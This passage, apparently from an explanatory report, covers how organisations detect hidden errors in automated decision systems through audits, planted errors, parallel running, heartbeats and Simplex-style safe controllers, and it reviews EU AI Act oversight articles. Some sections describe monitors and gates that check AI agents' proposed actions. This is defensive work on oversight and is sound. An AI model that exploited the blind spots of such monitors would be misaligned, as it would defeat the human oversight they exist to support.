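The rule of three applies to audits as it does to failure-free hours. If an audit of 3,000 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At 50,000 claims a month, that would mean up to 50 wrong decisions a month. If each case takes 20 minutes to check, the audit takes 1,000 hours, and lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would take 10,000 hours. If an audit of the same size finds three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.29 per cent.

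The agency can also use an audit to estimate the coverage of its automatic checks. Suppose the checks catch 475 errors in a month, and an audit of 3,000 unflagged decisions finds no errors. Up to about 50 errors may still have escaped the checks, so the coverage is at least 475 out of 525, or about 90 per cent.

As with any failure-free test, these figures hold only if the auditors know the right answers. If they follow the mistaken guidance about paydays, they will only approve more wrong refusals in a larger sample. Bajaj describes a similar problem at the UK Post Office, where audits treated the output of faulty accounting software called Horizon as the truth. The software led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches.

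Auditors can also mark correct decisions as wrong. If they do this once in every 1,000 correct decisions, an audit of 3,000 correct decisions will report about three errors, so a second person should rework every case that the auditors mark as wrong.

A sample of decisions will also miss any claim that the system lost before deciding it, so the agency should draw its sample from the claims it received. Wu's unscheduled analysis job had produced no output, so an audit could have found it only by starting from a list of the jobs that were supposed to run.

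### Planted errors

Real errors may be too rare to show how well a checker performs, so some organisations add artificial ones. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so detecting planted images does reflect real skill. Screeners needed to see about 100 planted images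 each for a rough ranking and nearly 500 for a precise one.

The score overestimated how many real threats screeners catch. They found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, but their detection rate for planted images was higher and rose over the years to around 90 per cent. The planted images would therefore suggest a miss rate of about one in ten, roughly half the rate in the covert tests. Some planted images are easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied this problem in a simulated screening task in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Screeners may also have recognised images they had seen before, since each type of machine drew on a library of about 1,000. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend a large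 library that is representative of the items screeners are meant to find.

It is hard to plant errors that represent the failures nobody has discovered. Suppose the agency plants 200 decisions based on garbled wage records, and its reviewer catches 166 of them, or 83 per cent. If she also finds 30 real errors, the agency will estimate that there were 36 in all and that she missed six. But if the real errors are of kinds she catches only a quarter of the time, such as the five-payday refusals, there were about 120 and she missed about 90.

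Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so planted images may keep screeners alert. But Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who rarely sees any threat other than planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. They recommend continuing covert tests as well.

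The method is most useful for testing whether an automatic check works at all. Wu deliberately broke rules that the system's checks were supposed to enforce. When one new check failed to react, the investigation led to the 67 checks that had been running empty code for months.

### Parallel running

Before replacing a system, an organisation can run the new one alongside it for a while and compare their decisions. Where they disagree, staff can check the records to see which system was right. If the two systems agree on a yes-or-no decision, they could both be right or both be wrong.

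Suppose each system is wrong on 1 per cent of decisions.

| | Independent errors | Half of each system's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on which the systems disagree | 1.98% | 1.00% |
| Agreed decisions that are wrong | 0.01% | 0.51% |

If the systems' errors are independent, a decision they agree on is wrong about once in 10,000 times. If they share half of their errors, it is wrong about once in 200. Systems that share errors also disagree less often, so a manager who took a low disagreement rate as a sign of quality would prefer them, even though the decisions they agree on are wrong about 50 times as often.

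Two checkers can agree more just because they rely on the same information. Potts and Sudhof compared the failure labels of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. When each model read the conversations directly, their agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when both read the same short report listing features that three models had tagged in the conversation, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Adding the conversation to the report lowered agreement to 0.77.

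Potts and Sudhof used only the report because that produced the most agreement, perhaps by helping the models apply the categories consistently. But if the report left out a factual error, both models would probably miss it and agree that nothing was wrong. The models agreed much less about whether a conversation contained a factual error, with a κ of 0.49.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many errors two checkers have both missed. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

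$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose an auditor and a caseworker independently check the same batch of decisions. The auditor finds 60 errors, the caseworker finds 50, and 40 errors are on both lists. The caseworker therefore found two-thirds of the auditor's errors. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are 75 in total, since 50 is two-thirds of 75. Together they found 70, so about five remain undetected. Allowing for chance alone, the number could be anywhere from none to about 11.

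The calculation assumes that the caseworker is no more likely to find an error the auditor found than one the auditor missed. If both tend to find the same easy errors, their findings will overlap more and the estimate of unseen errors will be too low. Separately written programs fail together on hard inputs for the same reason. As an extreme case, suppose the batch also contains 100 five-payday refusals that neither recognises as errors. They still find 60 and 50 errors, with 40 in common, so the formula still gives five unseen errors when there are 105.

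The estimate can also be too high. If the auditor concentrates on wage records and the caseworker on household details, they might find only 20 of the same errors. The formula would then give a total of 150, and the agency would look for 60 more errors that may not exist.

More checkers with the same training wouldn't find the 100 missed five-payday refusals. Someone could find some of them by taking a small random sample of decisions and working out each claimant's average income over the year. If the batch contained 5,000 decisions, a sample of 300 would include about six of these refusals, which is more than the formula's estimate of five unseen errors in the whole batch.

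## Which designs and rules reduce the remaining risk?

Once an audit exposes the five-payday refusals, a programmer can correct the benefit agency's income calculation in an afternoon. Protecting claimants from undiscovered faults is harder. Designers can make a hidden fault produce a signal, put an independent check between the fault and the claimant, or limit the damage the fault does before anyone notices it.

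### Heartbeats and expiry dates

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A second program, the watcher, raises an alarm when the messages stop. This works even if the first program has stopped completely, whereas an ordinary alarm requires the broken program to report its own failure.

Suppose a program sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses one message in 1,000. A watcher that reacts to a single missing message will raise about ten false alarms a week. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, false alarms almost disappear, but a real failure goes unnoticed for about three minutes. This assumes messages get lost independently. But network faults often last several minutes, so staff have to wait longer or accept some false alarms.

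A watcher with a list of expected jobs would have raised an alarm on the first day that Wu's unscheduled analysis job didn't run, if someone had remembered to add the job to the list. The watcher can also stop, as Wu's watchdog did for a week. Two watchers on separate machines can monitor each other, so an outage stays hidden only if both fail. Wu's incidents show what heartbeats could have caught, but not how much heartbeats reduce failures in practice.

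Like a watchdog timer, a heartbeat can't reveal wrong results that arrive on schedule. For a more demanding test, the agency could submit a made-up claim with a known answer every day, with an alarm that sounds if the right decision doesn't come back. This would expose a corrupted database or a bad update within a day, but only if the fault affected a kind of claim that somebody had thought to test.

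Designers can also make information or permissions expire unless someone renews them. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend this for the memory of AI agents, where a mistake from one session can influence later ones. An expiry date would have helped on the Malaysia Airlines 777, where the maintenance message about the failed accelerometer had no deadline. If permission to fly in that condition had lapsed after 30 days, the airline would have had to replace the unit in July 2001.

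If the 201 alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital expired every year and each took an hour to retest, renewing them would take about five weeks of one person's work annually. Testing the thyroid alert on a patient whose amiodarone was recorded under the new code would have revealed the fault by late 2010, more than two years before anyone noticed it. If staff had renewed the alert without testing it, the fault would have stayed hidden and the alert would have had a recent approval date. Expiry can also harm people directly. If benefit approvals expire unless claimants renew them, someone who still qualifies can lose their payments because a form was lost in the post.

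### A simple controller behind a complex one

A signal helps only if somebody can respond in time. If nobody can, an independent mechanism has to stop the fault. For systems that learn from data, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or sensors over copies of the same component, because copies share its design faults.

Diversity costs money, and spreading a fixed budget over several versions can make failures more likely. Foo summarizes this point in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Suppose three teams share one team's budget, and each program's failure probability triples as a result. If the single program would have failed on 10 per cent of inputs, a majority vote among the three fails on about 22 per cent, even if they fail independently. If the single program would have failed on 1 per cent,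 the vote fails on only 0.26 per cent. Sha concluded that the most important thing is a simple, reliable core that can keep the critical functions going.

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor decides which of them is in charge (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety. It can therefore be simple enough for engineers to verify, like Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel.

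*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Engineers have proved that a slow program, BubbleSort, is correct, but they can't verify a faster one. They allow the faster program only to rearrange the list, not to add, delete or change items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or doesn't arrive before a timer runs out, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. Without the restriction, the faster program could pass the order check by returning an empty list.

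The final answer is always right, however bad the fast program is, but it may take much longer. Checking a million items takes about a million comparisons. A good fast program needs about 20 million to sort them, while BubbleSort can need 500 billion. The design guarantees a correct answer by a deadline only if enough time is left for BubbleSort to finish.

A physical system is harder to monitor because there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the safe controller could still recover after the command. Suppose a warehouse robot is moving towards a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$. It can stop in time if its distance from the wall is at least

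$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the complex controller could accelerate the robot at the same rate between checks, the monitor has to take over while the robot is still at least 2.41 metres from the wall. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even though the monitor worked as designed.

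Engineers can allow for wet floors by making the monitor more cautious, but then it interrupts the fast controller more often on dry ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces these interruptions by adapting the safe region to current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. The system stayed safe in tests with injected faults and with a fast controller trained by imitation. As with any fault injection, the tests covered only the kinds of fault that the experimenters chose.

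Sha lists three conditions for the guarantee. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the safe controller or the monitor, the safe controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers assumed. Bad sensor data can defeat a monitor even when the first two conditions hold. For example, a monitor relying on the Malaysia Airlines 777's false accelerations would have calculated the aircraft's state incorrectly.

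Researchers have begun to put similar barriers around language models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks an AI agent's proposed changes to cloud computing systems before they take effect. It enforces its approval procedure strictly, but the changes it approves are right only with some probability. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes actions in an industrial plant and an independent evaluator decides whether they are admissible. The paper states that this arrangement doesn't inherit the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system. The benefit agency would face the same limitation, because a decision about a claim has no equivalent of a braking distance.

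### Showing the reviewer the evidence first

The agency can make its human reviewer more independent by giving her the wage records and asking for her decision before she sees the system's, so that she can't simply confirm it. In the heart-sound experiment, however, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation did no better after seeing it.

In the experiment, participants' first answers stayed about as accurate while the AI got worse. The agency could therefore make the reviewer's first answer final, so that the reviewer couldn't abandon a correct one. Software could compare that answer with the system's decision, and a second caseworker could settle any disagreement from the records. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, so the agency would need to try it.

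Independently reviewing all 50,000 monthly claims, at ten minutes each, would take about 50 full-time reviewers and defeat much of the purpose of automation. One reviewer could handle a random sample of one claim in 50. In a month with five paydays, that sample would contain about four of the 200 wrong refusals, enough for an alert manager to notice a pattern. The other 196 claimants would be protected only if the agency then searched for similar cases. If the reviewer follows the mistaken guidance about paydays, she will agree with the system on all four refusals.

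### Limiting the harm

A safe default is the action a system takes when it can't establish what to do. A railway signal turns red, and the benefit agency might keep paying a claimant while a caseworker investigates a doubtful refusal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the probability $q$ that the refusal is wrong. If a wrong refusal does $k$ times as much harm as a wrong payment, the agency should keep paying when

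$$q > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

For $k = 10$, the threshold is about 9 per cent. In the earlier example, only 4.5 per cent of flagged decisions were wrong, so paying by default in every flagged case would not be worthwhile. But if the agency could recover 80 per cent of wrong payments, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent and paying would be the better default. This calculation leaves out the hardship that repaying can cause. The default applies only to flagged decisions, so the weekly earner would still get nothing if no check flagged her refusal.

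Reversible actions give people more time to find a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that AI agents carry out low-risk actions automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and submit high-risk ones to independent verification. They also suggest measuring how many irreversible actions result from each model error. Confirmation takes time, and people can start approving actions out of habit if the agent asks too often.

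An action has to remain reversible until someone finds the failure and corrects it. If the agency deletes old wage records after a month, it can't correct a fault that stays hidden for two months. Earlier software versions also have to remain available. In the 2025 Airbus recall, airlines could return newer aircraft to an earlier version, though they did so only after people had been injured.

A cap on volume limits how much a system can do before a person must intervene. Sha mentions hospital pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery, including doses that could be lethal. Such pumps commonly limit how often a patient can receive a dose, so nobody has to check that the patient will use the button sensibly. But if a nurse loads a stronger solution than the one entered in the pump, every dose will be too large even though it is within the limit.

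The benefit agency, which normally refuses 10,000 claims a month, could require a manager's approval for any refusals above 12,000. If a faulty update refused everyone, this cap would stop it after 12,000 people instead of 50,000, and a daily cap would stop it sooner. A real rise in wages might also trigger the cap and delay correct decisions. The cap would not stop the 200 extra refusals in a five-payday month, because they are too few to reach it.

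In a gradual release, the agency lets a new version decide only a small share of the claims at first. If that share is 1 per cent, a fault that would have affected 200 people affects about two. The release takes longer, and the agency has to run two versions at once. Staff must also check the new version's 500 decisions against the original records. If nobody does, the small release limits the harm only until the agency expands it. The trial must also last long enough to include unusual months.

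### Where stopping is not safe

An airliner in flight cannot respond to a fault by stopping, as a train can at a red signal. Switching off its flight controls would be worse than many of the faults that might prompt it. Disconnecting the autopilot is safer, but it works only if the crew can fly by hand and know which instruments to trust.

The fallback therefore has to keep flying the aircraft. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a fallback based on the control rules of the older 747, which engineers had used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the fallback can handle, which limits how far designers can exploit the newer controller. Because the fallback is rarely used, it could also have a latent failure. Regulators require inspections that are meant to find such failures.

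### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies its strictest design rules to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in public services, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A language model that decided benefit claims would probably count as high-risk. The agency's original program would give the weekly earner the same wrong refusal, but it might not be covered at all, because the Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

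The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But in Skitka's experiments, teaching people about errors caused by this bias didn't help them notice events that the automated aid missed.

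For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than having two people at one screen. But it doesn't require them to use different evidence, so a poor photograph could mislead both.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and requires providers to declare the systems' accuracy. Providers may make systems robust through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require it. The declared accuracy covers only the AI system, not how many of its errors a supervisor catches.

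The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Some of the missing alerts at Brigham and Women's went unnoticed for longer than that. Deployers of many high-risk systems must also tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them, which might prompt the weekly earner to question her refusal.

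These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the requirements of Articles 14 and 15 unchanged.

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as decisions on public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
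| Systems for public authorities already in service before the rules apply | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Machinery will have separate AI requirements, which the Commission must add to machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

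The Act therefore requires more than a person's presence, since that person must have training, information and the power to intervene. But none of the three articles sets a share of errors that the person must catch, or expressly requires anyone to measure it. In practice, organisations may fall well short of the Act's aims. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to robustness, includes yes-or-no items such as whether an organisation has documented a system's error rates.

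### Functional-safety standards for AI

Standards for safety equipment cover the machine's part of the problem in more detail. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It offers guidance but no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to supply requirements. For road vehicles, developers following ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) give a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that an AI component is safe enough. The document covers hardware faults, development mistakes, and wrong outputs from a model that is working as designed.

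Neither of the 2024 documents sets a detection rate for human supervisors. ISO 26262, the general standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, comes closer by rating a hazard as less serious if most drivers could control it. Its most favourable rating for hazards that need a driver's response assumes that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm. But a driver can correct a sudden pull on the steering wheel because she feels it. The rating gives little reason to expect her to notice that the car's software has failed to recognise a pedestrian.

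### Does a rule need a person, or proof?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies can create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt flawed algorithms and shift the blame to the staff who supervise them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, with public review before it could go ahead.

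The experiments on monitoring support the first criticism for tasks where errors are rare or the supervisor can't see them, but the results from breast screening and colonoscopy show that it doesn't hold for every task. It is harder to test whether a policy makes officials more willing to adopt a bad algorithm.

There are also reasons to make a person responsible that don't depend on her spotting errors. A claimant needs to be able to appeal to someone who can consider new facts and change the decision. Someone must also have the authority to stop the system when a fault is discovered, which is why Kasneci and Kasneci want a named person to be responsible for its safety from end to end. These reasons justify giving her real power, but not assuming that she will catch a particular share of the errors. Blaming her for errors she couldn't have seen wouldn't protect anyone.

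*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight meets the law. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the supervisor has had training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation can pass while its supervisors miss most errors. An auditor can instead run an experiment in which supervisors monitor the system for a set time, and measure how many errors they detect and correct. That requires specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system. Some requirements, such as fairness, also have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt.

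Kasneci and Kasneci propose tracking how many deliberately planted errors reviewers detect. If the benefit agency's reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. She would have to read 50,000 decisions if the agency planted the errors at the natural rate of one in 1,000. Planting them more densely would shorten the test but overstate how well she detects errors at the natural rate. In either case, the result would apply only to the kinds of error the agency had planted.
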